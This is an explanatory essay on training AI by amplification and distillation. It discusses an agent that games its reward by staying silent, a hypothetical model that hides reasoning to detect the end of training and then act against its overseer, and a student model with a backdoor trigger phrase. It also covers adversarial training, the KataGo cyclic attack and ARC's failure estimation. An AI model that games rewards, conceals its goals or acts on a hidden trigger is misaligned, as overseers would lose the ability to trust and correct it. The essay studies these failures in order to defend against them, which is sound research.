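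The last of these is the main result, but its bound is very loose because it shrinks only with the cube of a logarithm as the event becomes rarer. With two possible actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the bound for a single step drops below 100% only if the demonstrator's own probability is under about 10⁻³⁴⁵⁶. The simple argument from 1 + θ gives a much tighter bound for one step, but its factors of 1 + θ multiply over many steps. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the result, says its authors believe the bounds could be much tighter.

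The guarantee also carries an additive risk. With α/w = 1%, there may be a 1% chance that the true model drops out, after which the guarantee no longer holds. Reducing that chance to one in a billion requires making α ten million times smaller, which raises the bound on requests for help by a factor of 10²¹. Actual behaviour can be much better than the bound. In a toy example, an imitator with about half a million possible models recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. Roughly three-eighths of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation. Even with α set at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help only about 487 times, and no client quit in 20 runs.

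The result assumes that the true demonstrator is on the imitator's list and that the world responds the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator acts. Cohen and colleagues concede that the first assumption is often unrealistic and that they have no general advice on choosing α.

In a comment on the announcement, Christiano tested the method on a hard case. Suppose there are N equally plausible models and N decisions. On every decision, one model differs from all the others, and on exactly one decision that model is the true one. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions then grows with 1/w, and w could be astronomically small for a model of a human. A coauthor of the paper replied that it is preposterous to expect errors to be arranged so neatly in the real world, where most wrong models would fail early and together.

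Christiano also considered what the method would mean for HCH, where a small excess risk for each person in the tree can multiply into a large one for the whole tree. If each of 2,551 people is 1% more likely to contribute to a disaster than the real person would be, the combined factor could reach 1.01²⁵⁵¹, or about 100 billion. He suggested that each person's excess risk may have to fall to 1/N in a tree of N people, and expected the number of questions to rise at least in proportion to N.

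Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that needs fewer questions, for yes-or-no decisions by humans who always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose the malign models have a combined prior weight of at most m. If "yes" outweighs "no" by more than m, the malign models cannot have decided the result, and the imitator can safely say yes. Otherwise, it asks the human unless all the remaining models agree. At first each question removes about half of the remaining weight, and later each removes at least one model, so the total number of questions is roughly log(1/m) + m/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. Since at most m/w malign models can each be as plausible as the true one, this comes to about one question per malign model, the rate that Christiano had guessed in 2018.

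Christiano agreed that the sketch settles the number of questions for this simplified case, but he thought there was a significant chance that m/w is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also expected efficient learning algorithms to run one model most of the time. If so, consulting many models at once could require far more computation for every answer.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often train a model to imitate, then reward it for good answers while penalising it for moving too far from the original imitator. In approval-based amplification, such a penalty could discourage the student from exploiting flaws in the overseer's ratings. Christiano thought it might help, but expected that developers would have to fix those flaws anyway.

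Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show how the safeguard can fail. The penalty is usually the KL divergence from the trained model to the imitator. If the imitator gives an act probability p, a trained model that makes the act certain incurs a penalty of log(1/p) nats. For the password leak, the penalty would be 20.7 nats if the imitator matched the overseer's probability of one in a billion, but only 6.9 nats if log-loss training left the imitator with a probability of one in a thousand. The trained model can therefore be far from the overseer even when it is close to the imitator and the imitator is close to the overseer.

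More training data may not remove these openings. The paper analyses an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and favours those with short descriptions. For any hypothesis about how the engineer behaves, there is another in which she behaves the same way until some new event occurs, then does whatever earns the most reward. The second hypothesis takes only slightly longer to describe, and data from before the event cannot distinguish it from the first. The imitator must therefore give it some probability, which a reward-seeking model can exploit once the event happens. As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain that have never happened before, but their number falls extremely slowly.

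The experiment used a language model, Mixtral, as the imitator. Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher, and rewarded it when the student in the conversation, also played by Mixtral, replied in a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the full reward. With a total budget of 20 nats for the conversation, the agent learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing either. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used little because Mixtral predicted more silence. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to this agent's 89% of the time. With a budget of 10 nats, it still preferred the original 85% of the time.

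Silence is far less serious than catastrophe, and the paper acknowledges that current systems are too weak to test the full theory. But the experiment does support one part of the theory, that an optimiser can lock an imitator into a simple pattern that its human sources would rarely show.

Measuring closeness by total variation would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under such a limit makes an action more likely only if that action earns the highest expected reward, even when the agent is held close to the trusted person rather than an imitation. If ε is 0.001, the agent then has a 0.001 chance of doing exactly what the limit was meant to prevent.

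The paper proposes replacing the ordinary imitator with the one that asks for help. This imitator's probabilities do not exceed the demonstrator's while the true model is in its top set, so a policy that stays within a given KL limit of the imitator also stays within that limit of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models. The paper adds that any rule against inhuman behaviour may also prevent useful behaviour that no human would have thought of.

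*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds caution into the reward model instead. The trained model did much better with a KL penalty than without one when the reward model was ordinary, but did better without the penalty when the reward model was trained to be pessimistic. Pessimistic reward models may therefore be an alternative to keeping the trained model close to an imitator, though better average performance is weak evidence about one-in-a-billion acts.

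### When the overseer outgrows the student

According to the announcement of the online imitation result, the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. In amplification, the student is smaller than the overseer it models. If the student cannot represent what the overseer does, developers have to settle for the nearest copy, which may be a bad one.

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano describes a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks over the pile. The robot can stack the blocks only if it takes ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as a human does. We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but by many natural measures it imitates the human best by knocking over the pile every time.

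| | Always fails | Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same as the human on a given trial | 5% | 0.25% |
| KL divergence from robot to human | 3.0 nats | infinite |
| KL divergence from human to robot (log loss) | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Two of the measures favour the useless robot, and the other two do not distinguish it from the useful one. A ratio bound does not help either. The human never stacks slowly, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the bound rules out slow stacking altogether. With r = 10, the robot may fail at most half the time and would have to ask for help the other half.

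Suppose the amplified engineer traces data through twelve files before she explains why a patch is unsafe, and the student can follow it through only three. The student can still learn to write explanations in her style, with plausible function names and a confident verdict. The more useful answer would be that the patch is too complicated for the student to judge, but if the engineer always reaches a verdict, training the student to copy her will penalise that answer. The gap between the engineer and the student may also widen with each round of amplification and distillation.

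In *Against mimicry*, Christiano responded by falling back on maximisation, for instance by having a rater score how well the student's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A rater could give slow stacking high marks. But maximisation brings back the risk that the student will exploit the rater, so he also looked for ways to repair imitation.

### Meeting halfway

One fix is for the human to do the task in a way the machine can copy. In the block example, she would stack the blocks slowly. Christiano's essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, turns this into a game with three players. Hugh, a human, always completes the task, but tries to look like the AI while doing so. Arthur, the AI, tries to look like Hugh. Eva, a second AI, tries to tell them apart. If Arthur keeps failing, Eva can tell he isn't Hugh, so he has to learn one of Hugh's successful methods to fool her.

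*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a companion essay, gives the example of a video game in which Hugh sometimes collects a star and Arthur cannot learn to. Eva may settle on the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. Arthur then chases stars he cannot catch and scores few points, even if he could have matched Hugh's score by other means. When Hugh sees Eva's rule, he stops collecting stars, and Eva has to find another difference. Christiano thinks researchers already do something similar informally when they choose demonstrations their systems can copy.

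The method can teach Arthur only what he and Hugh can both do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no way of moving in common, and Arthur learns nothing. Eva must also be able to tell success from failure, and Hugh must understand what in his behavior distinguishes him from Arthur. Both conditions are hard to meet for tasks that no unaided person can check.

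Wei Dai, a frequent critic of amplification, proposed that an overseer too advanced for the student to learn from should simplify itself, as a teacher does for a child. It could make its answers harder step by step and, when the student stopped learning, back off and look for another way to improve that the student might be able to follow. Dai emailed the idea to Christiano and reported no reply on this point.

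Simplifying the engineer's method loses some of the benefit of amplification. If she traces data through only three files, the student may learn to match her perfectly, and both will approve a patch whose flaw appears only in the fourth. She can avoid this if her simplified method includes sending patches that need more tracing back for her full checks. The student would then have to learn to recognise which patches to send back.

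## Agreement on every possible input

A student that sends the hardest patches back to the engineer still has to be right about the ones it keeps. Worst-case agreement sets a standard for all of them, including patches nobody has written yet. In its strict form, it requires that

Mₙ₊₁(Q) = Amp(Mₙ)(Q), for every question Q.

No one can test whether the student agrees with the overseer on every possible input, because there are too many inputs. If a patch has 1,000 characters and each can be any of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible patches. Christiano has said he does not expect any model to approximate anything well over all possible inputs. Strict agreement would also require the student to repeat the overseer's mistakes.

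The one-sided form only forbids disasters. Let K(Q, A) equal 1 if the overseer, shown question Q and answer A, would judge the answer catastrophic, and 0 otherwise. The student must then satisfy

K(Q, Mₙ₊₁(Q)) = 0, for every question Q.

Ordinary mistakes no longer count, so a student that rejected every patch would probably pass. Developers therefore also have to require good average performance. The overseer also has to recognise a catastrophic answer when she sees one, which may require informed oversight if the harm is well hidden.

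### Benign and malign failures

Even the one-sided standard probably can't be met if it covers every kind of catastrophe. In 2018 Christiano proposed narrowing it by separating benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the model does badly in a situation it can't handle. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it, as attackers exploit bugs in ordinary software. In a malign failure, the model stays competent but applies its intelligence to a goal the overseer would reject. Christiano thinks eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible, although they can be disastrous when the stakes are high. He is more hopeful about ruling out malign failures.

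One reason for this hope is that avoiding malign failures takes little ability. A model must know a great deal about software to spot every dangerous patch, but even a model with random parameters, which knows nothing, refrains from working against the engineer. Malign failures also require skill, and training builds skill only in the parts of a model that are active on the training questions. The parts that cause a malign failure should therefore be active during training, when developers can look for them.

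The distinction can be unclear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best fits the prediction. A small error in the prediction is mere incompetence, but it makes the search optimize strongly for the wrong thing. Christiano hoped that the distinction would be clearer for systems that aim to stay open to human correction instead of finding the best possible strategy. He called this hope highly speculative.

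Students A and B both violate strict agreement, and either could approve a disastrous patch. Their failures are benign, though, so both might pass a standard that forbids only malign failures.

Student C is harder to classify. It may have learned by accident to approve patches that contain its phrase, perhaps because every training patch with that phrase was harmless. That fault would be benign, though very dangerous once an attacker knew about it. But C might instead approve those patches because doing so serves some end the engineer would reject. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so she would need evidence about how C reaches them.

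### Searching for inputs that cause disaster

Christiano discussed adversarial training, verification and transparency as routes to a worst-case guarantee. In adversarial training, a person or a model (the adversary) searches for inputs on which the student fails catastrophically, and the student then trains on those inputs. When the adversary finds no more of them, developers hope that none remain.

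Developers can't test as many situations as the student will meet in use. Christiano imagines that the Nth failure turns up after 2ᴺ seconds of searching. A year of searching would then find 24 failures. If the student met new situations a million times as fast once in use, its first year of use would reveal another 20.

He proposes making it easier for the adversary to cause a failure than for one to arise in actual use. Developers could give the adversary tools for looking inside the student, or amplify the adversary with many calls to a model. They could also let the adversary set some of the student's internal activity directly, within limits, since an adversary with complete control could make any model fail. Finally, they could count suspicious reasoning as a failure even when it leads to no harm.

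Rohin Shah, who was later first author on Google DeepMind's paper on amplified oversight, objected that the adversary has to find every way a model can fail, because a single missed failure could cause a catastrophe. He thought an adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but that developers would find it very hard to know that it had. In a discussion with another reader, Christiano described a less demanding target. If a dangerous input exists, the adversary must be much more likely to find it during training than the student is to encounter it in use. A student that still does well in training is then probably safe.

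### Checking a fast model against a slow one

Verification tries to prove that no bad input exists. For example, a verifier might run the student on a whole range of inputs at once and show that every output in the resulting range is acceptable. This is very hard for a large network. The verifier also needs a precise specification of "acceptable", and nobody can write one for code review.

Christiano suggested that a slow model of the overseer could serve as the specification. Suppose developers trust H′, a model of the engineer. H′ with fifty calls to a trusted M is a program that a verifier can compare with the student. This program may be far too slow for everyday reviews, but it only has to run during verification. If the check succeeds, developers have turned a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one. The student can then replace M, and the next round can check a new student against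 the improved program.

The approach requires a trusted model to start from. Christiano proposed starting with a narrow range of questions or a weaker model. Developers might also leave the human out and begin with a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules.

Shah objected that verification would take too much computation. Most verification methods rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification, but here each consultation requires running the slow team. Christiano replied that the team takes only somewhat more computation than the student, so verification should also take only somewhat more. With fifty calls per question, the increase would be about fifty-fold. Shah suspected that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training, and that the ratio would get worse in more complex environments.

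Christiano thought this depended on the property. Reviewing patches well may use almost all of a student's capacity, while a basic safety property may be so easy to satisfy that some safe model lies close to any given model. Checking the easy property might then add little to the effort of training for the hard one. Shah agreed that his concern would not always apply and was therefore not a clear obstacle.

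### Looking inside the model

Transparency means understanding how a model reaches its outputs. Christiano illustrates its value with aliens who breed simulated humans to do mathematics. In every test, the humans solve the problem they are given. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would stop as soon as they saw a way to escape.

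Shah doubted that anyone could guarantee that transparency tools would reveal every possible failure in a form people understand. He also thought Christiano was assuming that models would not behave intelligently outside their training data. Christiano replied that he was making a weaker claim. He said a model may well behave intelligently in new situations, but the parts that make it intelligent must do something on the training data, because they were built only by improving performance there. Shah accepted this clarification, but his doubt about the tools remains.

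Another reader described a model that spends 99% of its reasoning on doing what the overseer wants and the other 1%, well hidden, on working out whether training has ended so that it can act against her. Christiano agreed that this was the threat to guard against. The reader thought only a complete understanding of the model could expose the hidden 1%. Christiano disagreed, arguing that developers need only a very good chance of noticing catastrophically dangerous reasoning. He guessed that about half of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was over whether anything like gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, could produce a worst-case guarantee.

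Christiano saw a danger in using transparency tools to correct a model as well as to inspect it. Many rounds of correction might remove the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't. If developers were at all unsure of their methods and they used the tools to find a potential catastrophe, he thought they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Describing an input without writing it

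Testing a model's outputs cannot reveal every input on which it misbehaves. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody is known to have factored. No adversary can write that input today, but someone may publish the factors while the model is in use.

Random tests are a poor substitute for an adversary. Hubinger calculated the chance that a model that has passed n random tests will fail at least once on m more questions of the same kind. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, that chance is m/(m + n + 1). To get it below 1% for the next million patches, the engineer would need about 99 million tests without a failure.

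In 2019 Hubinger developed an idea of Christiano's into a method called relaxed adversarial training. The adversary only has to describe a kind of situation, such as "any patch that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing an example. For a description α, the student's penalty is

P(α is true of an input in use) × P(the student acts unacceptably, given α).

The amplified overseer searches for a description that makes the penalty large and estimates both probabilities. For student C, a good adversary would offer "any patch that contains the phrase", and the penalty would be one in a million multiplied by one. Training could then penalize C's fault even if no test patch had ever contained the phrase.

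Christiano's original version left out the probabilities, so it had to ban descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", since every model fails on those inputs by definition. Hubinger's version can allow such descriptions because they add almost nothing to the penalty if the inputs are extremely unlikely. But this makes the standard weaker, because a low penalty means only that failures are unlikely in expected use.

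The method needs an overseer who can tell when the student would act unacceptably. The student is one of her assistants, so she may be able to draw on everything it knows, but Hubinger thought the guarantee would depend on progress in transparency. One commenter worried that training against the overseer's judgement would produce a student that merely looks acceptable. Hubinger replied that the judgement has to be reliable only until a model becomes deceptive. He hoped to use it to enforce an easily checked property that rules out deception, such as myopia, which means choosing outputs without regard to their later consequences.

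### Worst-case tests by an average-case overseer

An overseer who tests students also makes mistakes, because she relies on models that are good only on average. Christiano argued that such models are enough for this testing. Developers would have to set up the task "test whether this student is robust" so that the amplified overseer can split it into subtasks within the models' abilities. If 10% of the tests then go wrong, a faulty student may pass those tests, which is very different from failing on 10% of inputs. The overseer can keep testing. If a faulty student has a 10% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, its chance of passing six in a row is one in a million. But if all the tests miss the same fault, the student may pass every one.

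Dai questioned what "good on average" guarantees. Christiano had in mind results from online learning, in which a model keeps learning as questions arrive. These results limit a model's regret, the total amount by which it does worse than the best model in some comparison class. Dai pointed out that a model may still be well within the limit when training ends. If the limit leaves room for 1,000 more errors, the model could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without exceeding it. Christiano agreed and said developers would then have to run the test 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training.

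Dai also asked what "most" meant in Christiano's hope that the student would be benign at most steps of training. If it meant 99%, some versions of the student could still be malign. Christiano answered that developers could freeze a version that seemed good and test it for much longer.

They came closest to agreeing on a problem that Christiano did not claim to have solved. Errors that remain after training may appear later, when the questions change. By then, AI systems may be thinking so much faster than people that human corrections arrive too late. Christiano accepted that models would need more training when the questions changed, as any machine-learning system would. He hoped that by then people would be answering only very small, simple questions, which should be easier to learn without later retraining, or that the method could work without people. He put the chance of either at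 over 50%, assuming that amplification works at all. If neither happened, he was not sure that any formal guarantee was possible.

### Keeping injuries out of stories

Christiano also proposed an experiment on adversarial training, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried it out. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to make a language model continue stories without introducing injuries to the characters. The model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and a filter blocked the sentence if the estimate was too high. Human labellers could judge any sentence but were too slow to check them all, so they correspond to the overseer, and the classifier corresponds to the student.

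The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled snippets. The team then collected examples that fooled it, in three rounds:

- contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand;
- the language model GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which gave 12,514 more;
- contractors wrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the attacks so far, removing original snippets to keep the total the same. They set the filter to block any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%. It blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets, but raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

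The first and last classifiers each missed two injuries in 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 of which contained injuries. Adversarial training showed no benefit in this random test, but it did make deliberate attacks take longer. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the first classifier and 26 minutes to fool the last. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier by random sampling would cost about $10,000 in labelling, compared with about $8 for an attack with the tool.

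The contractors' later attacks were somewhat milder. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* reports that, in a sample of ten attacks for each classifier, the worst against the first classifier was about the loss of a hand, while the worst against the last only implied that a character's father had died. After publication, one of the researchers used the same tool to construct a more severe example in about 40 minutes, a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, low enough to pass the filter.

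Redwood later said its original announcement had been too positive. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks, which would have given it less protection against other kinds of attack. They also thought many of its failures came from its small size. Failing to realise that a sentence describes an injury is a benign error, the kind Christiano did not expect anyone to eliminate. Redwood concluded that future experiments should use catastrophes that only a competent model can cause.

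### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that safety researchers had often assumed robustness would come naturally as systems became more capable. Go is a favourable test of that assumption because the best programs are far stronger than any person and the game is adversarial. Their training also resembles amplification. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, has a network that learns to match the moves chosen by a slower search, as AlphaGo Zero's does. The search corresponds to the overseer and the network to the student.

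Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. When KataGo searched eight positions per move, the win rate fell to 15%, although an adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88%.

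The team then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the training. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a strategy now called the cyclic attack. It won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search. It also won 95.7% of games when the protected KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against the unprotected version, the attack still won 72% of games at ten million positions per move. Amateurs can beat this adversary because it plays badly apart from the cyclic attack.

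The search therefore shared much of the network's blind spot. This is expected, because the search uses the network to choose which moves to explore and to estimate who is ahead. A network that copied the search perfectly would still have lost many of these games. In amplification, developers hope that each round's overseer will correct the student's errors before the next student is trained. In Go, even a very large amount of extra search did not reliably correct this error.

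KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested how well this and other defences withstood new adversaries.

| Network | Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions searched per move by the network's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 97% | 4,096 |
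| KataGo, May 2023 | training on cyclic positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same training | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | positions from two later attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| Tseng and colleagues' network | nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| The same network, another adversary | nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |

The defences worked well against old attacks. The December 2023 network never lost to the original cyclic adversary, and the network from the nine-round experiment beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train that second network, beat it in 81% of games. Most of the successful attacks were still cyclic, with changes to the shape of the ring or the stones inside it that make little difference to a human player. One new kind of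 attack got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games when the network searched 512 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, and cyclic attacks beat it too. They suspect the problem comes from self-play, in which a program learns only from games against an opponent with the same strengths and habits.

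In both the Go and the injury experiments, finding failures was fairly easy, but getting the student to learn a general lesson from them was difficult. The defences may have made Go attacks harder, since later attacks won less often against heavy search than the first had. But these failures are again benign, because KataGo blunders in a way that helps its opponent and isn't pursuing another goal. They are good evidence that we shouldn't expect a student with no exploitable mistakes, but much weaker evidence about whether developers can rule out malign failures.

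### Estimating a failure rate without seeing a failure

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, are trying to calculate how often a model would fail catastrophically even if it has never failed in a test. According to one researcher's overview of ARC's work, developers would record structure in the model as it forms during training. They would use this record to improve an estimate, based on the model's parameters, of the probability of catastrophe on a given distribution of inputs. They would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

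ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. In the overview's example, each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose 1,000 numbers chosen at random have a total score of 40. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might assume that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The expected total for the remaining numbers is then zero, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

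Mathematicians have proved that plus and minus scores are about equally common, but they have not proved that different numbers' scores are unrelated. If the scores turn out to be related, ARC expects a structural explanation, which researchers could give to the estimator as "advice".

One of ARC's main results for neural networks concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with inputs drawn from a bell curve. The method calculates the mean, spread and other statistics of the first layer's output, uses them to calculate the same statistics for the next layer, and continues to the last layer. On average over networks with random parameters, it estimates the mean output to a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. ARC conjectures that for any architecture, some mechanistic estimator can at least match sampling in this average sense, and calls this the "matching sampling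 principle".

However, a trained student is not a random network, and a method for random networks could miss structure such as Student C's response to its phrase. With the right advice, an estimator might combine the phrase's frequency with C's response to it and arrive at an estimate of one in a million, where 10,000 sample patches would probably have shown nothing. The ARC researcher writes that they do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding and using such structure, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

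A deliberately planted backdoor could be harder still to detect. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a student, inspecting its finished parameters would not reveal the secret phrase. ARC therefore wants to follow the whole training process, which a company could do if it distilled its own overseer but not if it downloaded a finished student.

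The estimate also depends on which inputs the student will face. ARC is willing to learn about these from samples because nobody has optimised nature to fool people, whereas training may have optimised the model to fool them. ARC has spent little time on this part of the plan. But attackers choose their inputs, so an estimate for ordinary patches would not protect the engineer from someone who knew C's phrase. She would need a separate estimate for patches written by attackers, and samples of past attacks might be a poor guide to the next one.

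Finally, the plan requires a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs, though the function can be too slow to use in practice. A trusted model of the amplified overseer could serve as this function, but developers would first have to build one, and Christiano's verification scheme has the same starting problem. ARC also hopes to detect when a model's answer looks good for the wrong reasons, but according to the overview, nobody has yet formulated this as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

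## Agreement in the reasons for an answer

If someone asked the engineer why she rejected a patch, she could list her fifty subquestions in order. She could also name the two findings that decided the matter, point to the line of code that worried her, or say that she was trying to keep attackers out. A student could therefore have "the same reasons" as an amplified overseer in at least four senses:

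- it goes through the same steps in the same order;
- it reaches the same intermediate conclusions, and they have the same effect on its answer;
- it responds to the same features of the question;
- it has the same aim.

### A machine that looks up every answer

A student could agree with the engineer on every possible patch without reasoning as she does. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that shows why. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

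English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers who list every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its replies, including any clever puns, came from the programmers.

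A table of the engineer's verdicts on all 10²⁰⁰⁰ patches of 1,000 characters would work the same way. It would meet strict worst-case agreement for patches of that length without examining any code. Nobody could build it, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, but Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle.

Block compares his machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's play is brilliant, but the skill is theirs. Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that if the conversation machine lacks intelligence, that is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Who is right about intelligence matters little for amplification, because either way the table does none of the engineer's checks, even though its verdicts match hers.

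Block thought that some internal differences do not matter. He imagines Martians who talk and act just as we do but whose minds work differently. One species might reason directly in English, for example, while the other first translates each sentence into a more logical language. Block calls it "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians are intelligent. Similarly, a student may differ from the engineer internally without having worse reasons for its answers.

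### The same steps

In 1984 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways programs can be equivalent. They are weakly equivalent if they always give the same output for the same input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm to produce it. An email discussion archived at the University of Southampton, *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, explains that strong equivalence requires the programs to match, but not the hardware, so a brain and a computer could be strongly equivalent.

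In his class notes, *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn uses arithmetic as an example. To multiply 24 by 13, a pupil might add 3 × 24 = 72 to 10 × 24 = 240 and get 312. A computer can get the same result without using any of the same steps. It can repeatedly double 24, which is easy in binary, then add 24, 96 and 192, because 13 = 1 + 4 + 8.

A student can't be expected to repeat the overseer's steps. Suppose the model has 100 sequential layers and answers each question in a single pass. If each of the engineer's fifty subquestions depends on the previous answer, her team's work passes through 5,000 layers in sequence, in addition to her own thinking. The student has to produce its verdict in 100. It can do many computations in parallel within a layer, but it cannot carry out 5,000 steps that each depend on the one before. Letting it write out its reasoning would give it more steps, but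 would sacrifice the speed that made distillation worthwhile.

Students A, B and C all fail this standard, so we can't use it to decide which is the best copy. A weaker standard would let the student skip steps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use bubble sort in *Causal Abstraction* to illustrate how an account of a program can leave out steps and still be true. Bubble sort goes along a list, swaps any neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until nothing needs swapping. It turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3 on the first pass and 1, 2, 3 on the second. We could describe every comparison, only the list after each pass, or only the sorted list at the end.

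All three descriptions are accurate, but the last also fits every other sorting program. If developers ignore enough of the overseer's steps, they are comparing only behaviour, and if they ignore none, they are again requiring the student to follow the same steps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. Developers therefore have to choose which of the overseer's conclusions the student must preserve.

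### The same conclusions in the same role

Suppose they choose two questions. The engineer asks whether text from an outside user can reach a database query unchecked, and whether the new version of a library comes from its usual publisher. She approves the patch only if the first answer is no and the second is yes. For a patch P, call her answers A₁(P) and A₂(P) and her verdict V(A₁(P), A₂(P)).

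Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction gives a precise test of whether a student decides in this way. Developers first match each subanswer to its own part of the student's internal state, such as a group of neurons. Let h₁ and h₂ be the parts that are supposed to hold the first and second subanswers. Other parts of the student may remain unmatched.

The developers then perform an interchange intervention. They run the student on patch R and record h₁. They run it on patch P, but replace h₁ with the recorded value and let the rest of the computation continue. If h₁ does the job of the first subanswer, the student should now give the verdict that the engineer would give after hearing R's first subanswer and P's second:

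Student(P, with h₁ copied from R) = V(A₁(R), A₂(P)), for all P and R.

The same must hold for h₂, and for swaps of both states at once. Developers can find out what the engineer would say by giving her the swapped subanswers and asking for a verdict. This is one advantage of amplification over copying an unaided person, because the overseer's subquestions and their answers are already written down.

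| Case | Can outside text reach the query unchecked? | Is the library from its usual publisher? | Engineer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch P | yes | yes | reject |
| Patch R | no | no | reject |
| P with the first answer from R | no | yes | approve |
| P with the second answer from R | yes | no | reject |

The third case is the most informative because the engineer rejects both patches. A student whose h₁ stored only an overall verdict would still reject P after the swap, so a student that approves P must be combining a finding from one patch with a finding from the other.

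Student A, which runs a weaker form of the engineer's checks, should approve in the third case. It can still fail on hard patches. If it traces data through only three files and the unchecked text arrives through a fourth, h₁ will be "no" when the engineer's answer is "yes". A combines findings the way the engineer does, but its findings are less reliable.

Student B relies on the record of whoever wrote the patch. If patches P and R were both written by people with bad records, B rejects both, and it still rejects P whatever internal state developers copy over from R. B may contain a state that tracks whether outside text can reach the query, but if copying that state never changes the verdict, B doesn't use that information in its decision.

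If student C runs the engineer's checks on ordinary patches, it will pass swap tests on them. But when P contains C's secret phrase, C approves it whatever the swapped states hold. Developers have not matched the part of C that detects the phrase to anything. So the two subanswers do not fully account for C's verdicts, although a test on ordinary patches would suggest that they do.

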